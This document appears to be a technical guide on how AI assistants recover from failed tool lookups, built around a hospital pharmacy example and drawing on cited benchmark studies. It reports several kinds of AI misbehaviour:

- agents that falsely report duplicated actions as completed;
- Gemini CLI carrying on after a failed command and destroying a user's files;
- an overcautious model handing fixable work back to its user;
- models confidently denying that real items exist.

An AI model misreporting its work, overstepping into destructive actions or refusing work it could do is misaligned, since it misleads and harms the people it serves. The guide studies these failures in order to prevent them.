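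Newer models also differed in how they responded to a warning. It cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not help the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. When the count was withheld, neither model gave a wrong answer in more than 1.4% of cases.

Withholding prevents wrong answers mostly by replacing them with no answer. When the catalogue was faulty, correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Performance with a working catalogue did not suffer. The method was less effective against six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finalising it, reducing wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

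Dip and colleagues' software withholds a value only when it breaks a rule that every correct response must satisfy. If the check could be mistaken, as with learned rules, the software leaves the value in place and adds a warning. This default seems sensible, but it suits the pharmacy less well because a wrong dose usually does more harm than a missing one. The hospital might therefore also withhold doses that fail less certain checks, provided it has measured how often those checks raise false alarms.

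### Which checks to run, and in what order

The pharmacy's developer can add five checks, starting with the simplest.

1. **A status field.** The hospital's own software should set the status of every payload, and set it to "ok" only if the payload has passed the other checks. The empty result from the medicines list would then become:

   ```json
   {"status": "error",
    "reason": "The list returned no data. The drug may still be on it."}
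   ```

The Model Context Protocol and Anthropic's interface both have a field for marking errors, but the field needs an explanation beside it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an audit in which such fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberate failures but never gave a cause.

2. **Schema and freshness checks.** Before the call, the software should reject any parameter or value that the schema does not list. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real databases with one filter name changed. Checking parameter names against the published list cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8% because the agents could fix the name. After the call, the software should check that the payload contains a maximum dose in the right unit, that the drug and patient group match the request, and that the list is no older than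 its last scheduled update.

3. **A timeout.** When a lookup times out, the model should receive an error that says so. Developers should look for code that catches a timeout and returns an empty list, since that turns a signalled failure into a silent one. If part of the result arrived before the timeout, the payload should say that it is incomplete.

4. **A regular test query with a known answer.** Every few minutes, the software can look up a drug whose limit the pharmacists have confirmed, using the same route as a real question. It should also look up an invented drug, which should produce "not found". The interval between tests largely determines the time-to-alert for faults that affect the whole list.

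The checks themselves also need testing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in daily use in which 67 checks ran empty commands for months and so could not have detected anything. People reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of its silent failures, though that share is partly a result of Wu including only cases that the automatic checks had missed at first. Wu's remedy is to break the system on purpose and see whether each check responds.

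5. **A comparison with and without a filter.** Suppose the list has 40 entries for paracetamol, 12 of them for adults. A search for adult entries should return 12, a search for all the others 28, and a search without the filter 40. If the list ignores the filter, all three searches return 40, and 40 + 40 does not equal 40. The comparison costs two extra queries and works only if every entry states a patient group.

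A version that takes less work changes *adult* to *child* and checks whether the count changes. Dip and colleagues caught 26 of 28 ignored filters this way. But Li and colleagues warn that an unchanged result proves little with only a few dozen records, because two groups can have the same count by chance. Neither version helps if the model omits the adult filter, because there is no filter to test.

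## Retrying, repairing and changing source

A lookup can fail even when the source is still available. The pharmacy's database may have dropped one connection, or the assistant's login may have expired overnight. Trying again then takes the doctor a few seconds, which is quicker than having to make a telephone call. The table lists five repairs, roughly in the order to try them.

| Repair | When it is safe | What to tell the user |
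|---|---|---|
| Repeat the lookup | The call only reads data, and the error looks temporary | Nothing, if it works |
| Log in again | The assistant uses the same account, with the same rights | Nothing, if it works |
| Correct the call | The corrected call still asks the user's question | Any change in what the assistant looked up |
| Use a saved copy | The data changes slowly, and the copy has a date | That the live source is down, and the date of the copy |
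| Use a second source | The hospital has approved the substitute in advance | Which source the answer comes from, and how it may differ |

After any of the first three, the answer still comes from the hospital's own list. Correcting the call needs the most care of the three. If the list rejects *adult_frail* and the assistant tries *adult* instead, the lookup will succeed but return the limit for the wrong patients.

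### Repeat, correct or stop

Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the assistant should do next. After a dropped connection or a rate limit (a cap on how many calls a user may make in a given time), it should repeat the call. If the error shows which value is bad, it should correct that value. If it is denied permission, it should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

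Models often fail to retry after a temporary error, which is the simplest case. Five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Other agents repeat calls too often. Woo and colleagues cite Kraishan's finding that, in as many as 22.2% of trials, agents made at least three consecutive calls to one tool.

Ordinary software can handle simple retries for the model. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. One automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's successes on rate-limited tasks from 21 of 48 to 46 of 48. Two other models, which had less room to improve, went from a combined 65 of 96 to 74 of 95.

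Giving the model advice worked less well. When an agent tried to finish too early, Gupta sent it either a neutral message offering another turn or a list of unfinished steps that ended "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." GPT-4o mini completed 124 of 216 tasks with the list and 142 with the neutral message. In all 20 cases where only the neutral message led to success, the task had hit a rate limit and the agent given the list stopped without another tool call. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in a separate experiment. Gupta could not determine which part of the list caused the drop, but the last line is a likely cause. A developer who tells an assistant to report failures should therefore have the software retry first, so that the assistant reports only the failures that retrying didn't fix.

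### How many attempts, and how far apart

Three is a common limit. Google's agent framework, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. The waits between attempts usually double, so that a struggling server has time to recover:

wait before retry *k* = *b* × 2^(*k* − 1)

With *b* = 1 second, the waits are 1, 2 and 4 seconds. Developers often add a small random delay so that assistants do not all retry at the same time.

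If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is *pⁿ*. At *p* = 10%, three attempts reduce the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. But attempts during an outage are not independent. If the database is down for an hour, three attempts in the first ten seconds will all fail, and an immediate fourth will also fail and make the doctor wait longer.

Only one layer of the software should retry. If the database library, the wrapper and the model each make three attempts, one question can send 27 requests to a server that is already in trouble.

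Retrying a call rarely fixes a silent failure. An outdated list returns the same limit every time, and when the people search came back empty, the models that tried other search terms found nothing either.

### Error messages that lead agents astray

An error message can also include instructions for repairing the failure, but many are written for people. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used Model Context Protocol servers, which offer tools to models. Of these messages, 949 gave a next step, and about half of those steps depended on something the server could not know about its caller. For login errors, 62 of 67 steps required running a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page, none of which an assistant can do if it can only call tools.

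Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models in 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven kinds of failure. Each scenario replayed a task up to one call, made that call fail, and let the model continue after one of several messages. The table shows how often the models completed the interrupted step.

| Message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 5% |
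| The cause and a step written for developers | 45% | 6% |
| The cause and a step naming the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

For the expired login, the developers' step was a terminal command, and the better version named the login tool. For the rate limit, the developers' step was "Wait before retrying," and the better version named the call to repeat after a few seconds.

When a call hit the rate limit, agents did far better with the vague message "Operation failed." than with the accurate cause, because agents that did not know about the limit often just tried again. The test made this look safer than it is, since the repeated call always succeeded immediately, and a real service might have rejected it. The agents also had no clock, so they could not have waited. The software should wait, then repeat the call itself or tell the model which call to repeat.

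The wording made little difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as "40 gallons" where the tool expected a number, because the model could identify what to fix.

### Why the most capable model stopped most often

Adding the terminal command to the cause reduced the repair rate for expired logins by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test, the rate fell by 69 points, from 75% to 6%. Astra had the login tool, and the credentials were in the conversation. In 48 of the 68 trials where it did not repair the login, its final message left the problem to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in.

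Xu and Wu call this *literal compliance*. Older models tended to ignore the command and log in anyway, while Astra treated the command as the repair, could not run it, and stopped. This explanation fits OpenAI's warning to developers that Astra can take written boundaries too seriously and hand work back too soon. The experiment did not test the explanation directly, and all five models came from one company.

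The same caution may be useful elsewhere, so a developer would not want to train it away to fix a problem caused by a badly worded message. In OpenAI's own test, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to look for a way around an access barrier.

Changing the error message is easier. A developer who cannot edit someone else's server can have a small model delete the suggested next steps from the message before the assistant reads it. This raised the repair rate for expired logins from 45% to 82%, and processing all 949 messages cost nine US cents. Rate-limit messages should keep their next steps, because 95% of calls went unrepaired when the message gave only the cause.

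### When a permission error means stop

Xu and Wu also tested a session that was still logged in but had lost permission to use one tool. No agent recovered when the error message gave only the cause, but 53% did when it named the login tool.

The agents that stopped acted reasonably. Software normally receives a refused permission as HTTP status 403, and Xu and Wu note that stopping is consistent with HTTP's rules for interpreting that status. Logging in again worked in their scenarios only because they had designed the scenarios that way. In a hospital, a refusal more often means that somebody decided the account should not see the record.

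The assistant can renew an expired session once with the credentials it already has, because this only restores access the hospital had granted. If the source refuses a valid session, the assistant should stop, unless the refusal message or the hospital's instructions name an approved way to regain access. It should not try a colleague's account or look for the same record in another system.

### Saved copies

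A saved copy is safe to use if the data is unlikely to have changed since the copy's last update. Last night's copy of the medicines list will usually have the right dose, but last night's stock count may be useless by noon. The hospital should set a maximum age for each kind of data, counted from the source's last update, not from when the copy was made. Even a recent copy can miss an urgent change, such as a safety alert that lowered a dose an hour ago, so the assistant should include the copy's date in its reply: "The medicines list is offline. In last night's copy, the limit was 3 g in 24 hours. Please check for alerts issued since then."

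Developers cannot rely on the model to allow for the age of the data. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) had agents check whether an action had gone through before repeating it. The agents repeated a completed action in 0.8% of cases when the records were up to date and in 13.4% when the records lagged by two or three minutes, even though the tool descriptions stated the lag. Software should enforce a maximum age for the data and include the data's date in the payload.

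### Second sources

Switching to another source is harder for models than repeating a call. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine models 400 tasks in which a chosen tool broke. If the fault was temporary, the agent had to repeat the call. If it was permanent, the agent had to switch to another tool, or stop if there was none. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail:

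| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Agents coped best when the broken tool had one direct substitute. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 18 percentage points higher on undisturbed tasks, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher.

Agents find it harder to recover when the alternative route is longer. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks that required searching a collection of 1,665 tools. The researchers then blocked some of the tools but always left at least one way to finish. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks with nothing blocked, around 30% when one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Silent failures hurt performance more than error messages or misleading substitutes did.

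Whenever an agent was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points. A real assistant would do worse, because nobody would tell it that its answer was wrong. In failed runs with blocked tools, the agents had already found a useful tool before 71.1% of their unhelpful calls but chose something else.

The hospital should therefore choose the backup sources in advance and set the order in which the assistant tries them, starting with the live list, then last night's copy, then the national medicines reference. An agent left to find its own substitute may pick a bad one, as happened when agents answered from a decoy file without saying so. Before approving a backup, the pharmacists should check that it does not get its data from the source it would replace, and note where the two differ.

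### Actions that may already have happened

Repeating an action, unlike repeating a lookup, may do harm. Suppose the assistant also orders stock, and its order for 20 boxes of paracetamol times out. The order may have failed, may have gone through with only the confirmation lost, or may still be on its way. If the assistant sends it again, the pharmacy could receive 40 boxes.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that the software attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service recognises it as a repeat and does not act on it again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, use this to define when a retry is justified:

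K or, for every *w* in *W*: ended(*w*) and no effect(*w*)

*K* means that a valid key protects the retry. *W* is the set of everything that could have happened, given what the assistant can see. Without a key, the assistant may retry only if the first attempt has ended without effect in every case in *W*. A search that finds no order doesn't prove this, because the order could still be processing or the search results could be out of date.

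Li tested this with simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. The instructions stated that every action should happen exactly once. The table shows how often six leading models caused a duplicate.

| What happened to the first request | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| It went through, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and went through 90 seconds later | 56% |
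| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models did well in the first case because they checked before retrying. In the second case, the check found nothing, so they sent the request again and both requests went through. In the third, they received no error. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, agents reported the task as completed.

Waiting before the check helps only if the developer knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%. Offering a key on every action worked better, and this change alone cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Automatic retries of the kind that work well for lookups lowered from 72% to 50% the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once. The developer must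 switch them off for any action that has no key.

Software should also create and attach the key, because models can mix keys up. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna was given the right key and an invalid one. It used the right key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its content and a block of time, so a retry normally gets the same key but would get a new one if it fell into the next block. Storing the key with the order and reusing it is safer.

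If the service accepts no keys, the assistant can check, wait, or carry on with steps that do not depend on the order. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two options, undoing the action where possible and handing the task to an authorised person. The assistant should tell the user that the outcome is unknown: "The order timed out and may have gone through. Please check with the supplier before ordering again."

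### The Gemini CLI file loss

A step that depends on an earlier action also needs a check that the action worked. In July 2025, a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what followed, based on his published analysis:

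1. The assistant ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the assistant carried on as if the folder existed.
2. It moved the files there one by one. When the destination does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead.
3. Every file got the same new name and overwrote the one before, so only the last survived.

Checking for the folder after step 1 would have prevented the loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a "purported" record of the session and says only that the tool "reportedly" deleted the files. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the user has since deleted his post. The sequence therefore rests on one person's detailed account.

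### A stopping rule

The hospital should decide in advance when the assistant has to stop trying. For the medicines list, the rule could be:

- Make at most three attempts at a lookup, including the first. Never repeat an action without a key or proof that the first attempt ended without effect.
- Stop after 10 seconds, even if attempts remain. With a two-second timeout and waits of one and two seconds, three attempts take at most nine, which leaves a second to read the saved copy.
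- Use only the accounts, tools and sources that the hospital has approved for the question. A block is never a reason to seek wider access.

The software around the model should enforce all three limits, since a model that is trying hard to finish may not. When it reaches a limit, it should refuse further calls and give the model a record of what happened:

```json
{"status": "error",
 "reason": "Medicines list timed out",
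 "attempts": 3,
 "saved_copy_from": "2026-12-04",
 "next_step": "Do not call this tool again. Tell the user the list is offline."}
```

The next step is one that the assistant can carry out with no tool at all.

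## Deciding whether to stop or to answer from memory

Sometimes every fallback fails. For example, a doctor needs a dose, but the pharmacy's live list is down, last night's copy is missing, and the national medicines reference does not respond. The assistant can either stop or give a dose from the model's memory and label it as such.

### The case for each policy

Because the hospital told its doctors that the assistant answers from the hospital's list, a doctor who sees a dose in the reply will probably take it for the hospital's limit, even if the assistant puts a caveat above it. That is a good reason to make the assistant halt whenever its approved sources fail. Halting is also easy to test, because any dose in a reply after a failed lookup counts as an error. It also makes outages noticeable. If the assistant filled the gaps well, the list could stay broken for weeks before anyone complained.

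But the doctor still needs a dose after the assistant stops. They may ask a general chatbot, or rely on their own memory at the end of a long shift, and either could be less reliable than the assistant. A developer who wants the assistant always to help could add that an answer honestly labelled as coming from memory breaks no promise, because the assistant isn't claiming that it comes from the list. Doctors weigh uncertain information every day and can judge how far to trust a labelled figure.

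An assistant that always answers from memory may invent a bank balance, which is useless however it is labelled. One that always stops will refuse to give even the boiling point of water, which protects nobody. This favours deciding case by case, but a model that decides during the conversation may answer whenever it has a plausible figure. The hospital can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of question the model may answer from memory and having software apply those decisions.

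### A rule for choosing

Let *p* be the chance that the model's remembered answer is right. A right answer gains the user *b*, a wrong one costs *h*, and no answer costs *c*. On average, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*, and halting is worth −*c*. Answering is therefore better when

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* > −*c*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*h* − *c*) / (*b* + *h*)

Only the ratios between the three values matter, so the hospital can set *b* to 1 and ask its pharmacists how many right answers make up for one wrong answer, and how many unanswered questions are as bad as one wrong answer. If they say 9 and 18, then *h* is 9 and *c* is 0.5. The table shows the threshold for these and some other invented values.

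| Situation | *b* | *h* | *c* | Answer from memory if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer does little harm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary question | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Emergency with nobody to ask | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.40 |
| A wrong answer could kill | 1 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| Emergency in which a wrong answer could kill | 1 | 99 | 5 | 0.94 |

Urgency lowers the confidence an assistant needs before it answers from memory. The threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.40 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, but only from 0.985 to 0.94 when the penalty is 99, so an emergency alone doesn't justify guessing.

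The two fixed policies are extreme cases of the same rule. Always halting makes sense if a wrong answer is so harmful that the assistant's memory is never reliable enough to meet the threshold. Always helping makes sense if having no answer is at least as bad as having a wrong one, or if users catch nearly every error.

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine could reject an unclear character and leave it to a person instead of guessing. This is known as the *reject option*.

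Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied similar reasoning to language models. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the notation above, *h* and *c* are both zero, so the threshold is zero and a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. The rule above gives the same threshold when *h* = 9 and *c* = 0.

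### What a label changes

If a label led users to catch 60% of wrong answers, only 40% would still do harm. The average harm from a wrong answer would fall from 9 to 3.6, and the threshold for an ordinary question would fall from 0.85 to about 0.67.

This calculation overstates the label's benefit, because a doctor who catches a wrong dose still doesn't have the right one. Each caught error should therefore count as a loss of *c*. The average loss from a wrong answer is then 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.9, and the threshold is 0.69.

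The correction matters more in an emergency, where *c* is 5. Without it, a wrong answer would seem to cause a smaller loss (3.6) than no answer, and under the rule the model should answer even if it were certain to be wrong. The correction raises the loss from a wrong answer to 6.6 and gives a threshold of 0.21.

A label may also lead users to discard correct answers. If they discarded 20% of those, the ordinary threshold would rise back to 0.74. The 60% and the 20% are both invented, and real users may pay much less attention to labels.

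### The dose and the balance

The model's memory can support two different statements about paracetamol: that the usual adult maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours, and that 4 grams is the hospital's own limit for this patient.

Suppose the model is right about the usual maximum 98% of the time, and the hospital's limit matches that maximum for 80% of patients. Then *p* is 0.98 for the general statement and about 0.78 for the statement about the hospital's limit. At the ordinary threshold of 0.85, the assistant may give the general figure but not present it as the hospital's limit. The general figure is worth less to the doctor, who asked for the hospital's limit, but even if *b* is only 0.3, the threshold is 0.91, still below 0.98.

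The general figure is safe only if the doctor doesn't mistake it for the hospital's limit. If the doctor gives 4 grams to a frail patient whose limit is lower, the patient comes to the same harm as if the figure had been false. The reply therefore has to mention that the hospital's limit may be lower, especially for frail or underweight patients. If the doctor has already said that the patient is frail, the 80% no longer applies, and the assistant shouldn't offer the general figure as a guide.

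The result also depends heavily on *h*. Too much paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage, so the pharmacists might set *h* to 99 instead of 9. The threshold is then above 0.98 even for the general figure, and the assistant should halt unless tests show that the model's reliability exceeds the threshold.

The bank balance doesn't require such care. The model has never seen the account, and an amount of a few thousand dollars has hundreds of thousands of possible values when stated to the cent. *p* is therefore so close to zero that the assistant should halt at every threshold in the table.

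### How often memory is right

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recall facts without searching and whether they abstain when they don't know. Its questions cover business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

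The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The best model scored 4.8 on the original test, according to *AA-Omniscience*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. In October 2026 the company introduced a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

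| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Right, of the questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 knows more, but Carbon would be better for answering from memory because it declines more of the questions it would get wrong. With the ordinary values of 1, 9 and 0.5, a hundred of Fable's replies would score about −135 and a hundred of Carbon's about −1, while an assistant that always halted would score −50. On questions this hard, answering from memory is therefore better than halting for Carbon but worse for Fable. Google was offering Carbon only to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

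This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable, because the prompt did not tell the models that a wrong answer would lose nine times what a right one gains. Under the test's own scoring, a wrong answer cancels one right answer and declining carries no penalty. That makes the threshold 0.5, so a model aiming for a high net score should answer even when it is only 51% sure. A model that scores well may therefore answer far too readily for a pharmacy.

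Textbook facts such as the usual paracetamol dose are much easier than these questions, so *p* should be higher for them. It will be lower for recent or obscure facts. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, wrote 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and put them to eight models, with and without passages from the sources the articles cite. These are the results for GPT-5, the best of the eight:

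| Questions | Right from memory | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Needing one fact | 39.4% | 83.5% |
| Needing two linked facts | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| On documents from 2024 | 48.4% | 81.4% |
| On documents from 2025 | 30.4% | 83.5% |
| On science and technology | 58.2% | 85.5% |
| On culture | 29.8% | 80.9% |

GPT-5 did about equally well on both years with retrieval, but much worse on 2025 when answering from memory, presumably because its training data contained less about that year.

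Retrieval also hides differences between models. On questions needing one fact, Llama 4 Scout scored 73.5% with retrieval, only 10 percentage points behind GPT-5, but 7.7% from memory. A developer who chooses a cheap model because it does well with a working source will therefore lose more accuracy when the source fails.

Longer answers contain more facts that can be wrong. In *HalluHard* (2026), a set of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false or unsupported information in 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. That model is from 2025. Newer models store more facts, but they too will have the least information about whatever changed after their training.

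### Estimating the chance for one question

An average over a test doesn't give *p* for the question the doctor has just asked. The model could estimate it by stating how sure it is of its answer. This works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, found that the wording of a question can be a better guide than the model's confidence. Deng compared two ways for an assistant to remember its users, by training on their past conversations or by searching them. A small classifier that read only the question was better at choosing between the two for each question than several methods based on the model's own probabilities, including one that asks the model how likely its answer is to be true.

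The experiment used small models and 50 invented users. Its questions were probably easy to classify, because those about facts in the conversations had the form "What city does this person currently live in?", while those about missing facts had the form "Has this person ever mentioned a peanut allergy?" Real questions are harder to tell apart. But the result supports a simple approach, in which the hospital sorts questions by kind and measures *p* for each kind.

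For general adult doses, the pharmacists could write 200 questions with known answers and have the model answer them without the list. If it gets 190 right, its true accuracy is probably between 91% and 97%, which meets the ordinary threshold of 85% but not the threshold of 98.5%. The model would have to get all 200 right to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy exceeds 98.5%. For the most dangerous drugs, the hospital may never have enough evidence to let the assistant answer from memory.

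The estimate also goes out of date. When a new guideline changes some doses, the model's remembered answers for those doses become wrong even though the model hasn't changed. The pharmacists should repeat the test after major guideline changes and whenever the developer switches to a different model.

### When the model hasn't heard of something

A model can decline a question it can't answer only if it recognises the gap in its knowledge. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 27 models with questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 questions were in a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. Another 300 questions concerned things that the wiki covered only later, such as copper horse armour. As far as the researchers could tell, the models' training didn't contain those answers either.

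The models answered either without the wiki, with five passages from a single search, or with up to two further searches whenever they judged the passages insufficient. These are the averages over 40 combinations of model and thinking setting:

| | No retrieval | One search | Further searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
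| Unanswerable: answered anyway | About 50% | About 30% | About 36% |
| Answerable: answered correctly | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The models in the column without retrieval are in a similar position to an assistant whose source is offline, and their figures are the worst. They declined to answer only about one in six of the questions they could not answer correctly. A model's willingness to answer is therefore a poor sign that *p* is high.

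A single search raised the rate of admissions in 38 of the 40 combinations. The passages on horse armour listed leather, iron, gold and diamond, so a model could tell that copper was missing. In the earlier finding from *HopRefusalBench*, by contrast, a search tool overturned many correct refusals. The models in the Minecraft test had few refusals to overturn because they rarely refused without retrieval, but they too became less cautious when they could keep searching.

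After further searches, models admitted less often that they couldn't answer in 30 combinations, and their answers to the other questions barely improved. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. More searching produces more passages that look relevant, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the extra text. This is another reason for the pharmacy to limit how long the assistant searches.

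Denials may be even more dangerous than wrong figures, because a false denial can sound careful. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide none, then offered the figure for golden armour. The correct answer was four. Similarly, an assistant could tell a doctor that a newly approved drug doesn't exist and suggest another with a similar name.

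When the models had no passages, 8 of the 13 that could run with or without thinking admitted ignorance less often when they thought before answering, and none did so more often. This was mostly because they instead denied that whatever they were asked about existed. Larger models gave more correct answers but did not admit ignorance more often.

The test covers one game, and its prompt included no reminder that the game might contain items newer than the models' knowledge. Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a reminder would help, but it takes only two sentences, so the pharmacy's developer might as well add one: "A drug you don't recognise may be new. Never say that it doesn't exist."

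Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could have answered. A small Qwen model admitted not knowing in 35.7% of the unanswerable cases before such training and in 89.3% after it, but the trained version attempted only 43.6% of the questions whose answers were in the wiki.

### Giving up a correct answer

Models also make the opposite mistake of relying too little on memory. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, gave small models tools for searching the web, running code and reading files. When a search returned nothing, the models sometimes replied "insufficient information", even though they could answer correctly without the tools. They also sometimes replaced a correct value from memory with a wrong one from the web.

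Both errors appear in examples from Qwen3-8B, but they were not counted. The best indication of their effect is the model's score on 198 difficult science questions, which fell from 44.9% to 39.9% when it could use the tools. The drop amounts to only about ten questions, and other effects of the tools may have contributed.

Do and colleagues found that models were more resistant to bad search results. When the search missed at least one of the documents needed, GPT-5 still answered 55.4% of questions correctly, got 18.1% wrong and declined the rest. Models that could already answer correctly from memory tended to keep that answer. But these models were mostly much larger than Qwen3-8B, and they received unhelpful passages, whereas Qwen3-8B sometimes received nothing. The strongest search agents described earlier mostly answered from memory even when the tool reported that the search had failed.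 A developer therefore has to find out which way a particular model errs.

When the medicines list is broken, an empty result says nothing about the drug, so *p* for the usual adult dose is exactly what it was before the lookup. The model can only take account of this if the software tells it that the list has failed. The same message can also set out what the model may say from memory:

```json
{"status": "error",
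 "reason": "Medicines list timed out. This says nothing about the drug.",
 "allowed_from_memory": "Usual adult dose, labelled as general knowledge",
 "not_allowed": "The hospital's own limits"}
```

### Partial answers

A doctor may ask in one message for the maximum dose of paracetamol, whether it is safe with warfarin, and whether the ward has any left. If only the medicines list is down, the assistant can still check the stock database. It should treat each part as a separate question with its own *p*, *h* and *c*, and say which parts it left out.

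Splitting the question also makes it easier to meet the threshold. If a reply makes four statements that are each 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is only 81%. The whole reply falls below the 0.85 threshold, although each statement is well above it. If the doctor needs all four statements to be right to act safely, the assistant should compare the 81% with the threshold.

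Some omissions make a partial answer dangerous. A maximum dose given without the lower maximum for frail patients looks complete, so the doctor has no reason to ask for more. If the assistant can't supply an exception that could change what the doctor does, it should at least say that one may exist, or withhold the dose.

When the assistant can't give any figure, it may still be able to help the doctor find one. It can name the duty pharmacist or say which page of the printed guide to open. These details should come from text the developer has stored with the assistant, because a wrong telephone number from memory would waste time the doctor may not have.

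### When the operator forbids fallback

Some operators will not accept any answer from memory. A bank may have to show auditors the record behind every figure it gives a customer, and a hospital may have promised its regulator that doses come only from the approved list. In such cases the assistant should stop even if *p* is above the threshold, because the operator usually has more information than the model about the harm a wrong answer can do and is accountable for the result.

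The operator should still weigh the downsides of its ban. If doctors turn to a general chatbot whenever the assistant stops, the ban hides the risk from the hospital without reducing it. A second approved source, or a pharmacist on call at night, would help patients more.

An operator that bans answers from memory should still let the assistant say it stopped because its source is offline. Otherwise, the assistant has to refuse without an explanation or invent one, which would misrepresent why it refused. The operator should also let it give emergency contacts.

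If a model tends to answer from memory even when the system prompt forbids it, the software can skip the model once the lookup has failed for good and send a fixed message: "The hospital's medicines list is offline, so I can't give doses. Please call the duty pharmacist." This also works when the developer has never tested how the model responds to a failed lookup.

### Defaults for each kind of question

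The hospital can now set a default for each kind of question, to apply when all approved sources have failed and the operator allows fallback. An answer given under such a default leaves more of the responsibility with the user, who often can't tell whether it is correct. Many questions belong to more than one kind, so high stakes override the default for stable facts, and the assistant should never invent a private or live value, however urgent the question.

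| Kind of question | Example | Default response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or live | An account balance, the ward's stock | Halt and say which source failed | Memory does not contain the value, so *p* is close to zero |
| Public but changing | The current guideline for a disease | Halt on the current version. Describe an older one only with its date and a warning that it may have changed | *p* falls with every change since the model's training |
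| Public and stable | The boiling point of water, what paracetamol is for | Answer, with a label | *p* is high and most errors do little harm |
| High stakes | The maximum dose for a frail patient | Halt and refer the user to a named person, unless tests on that kind of question show that *p* is above the threshold | The threshold may be 0.985 or more, and few tests can show that *p* is so high |
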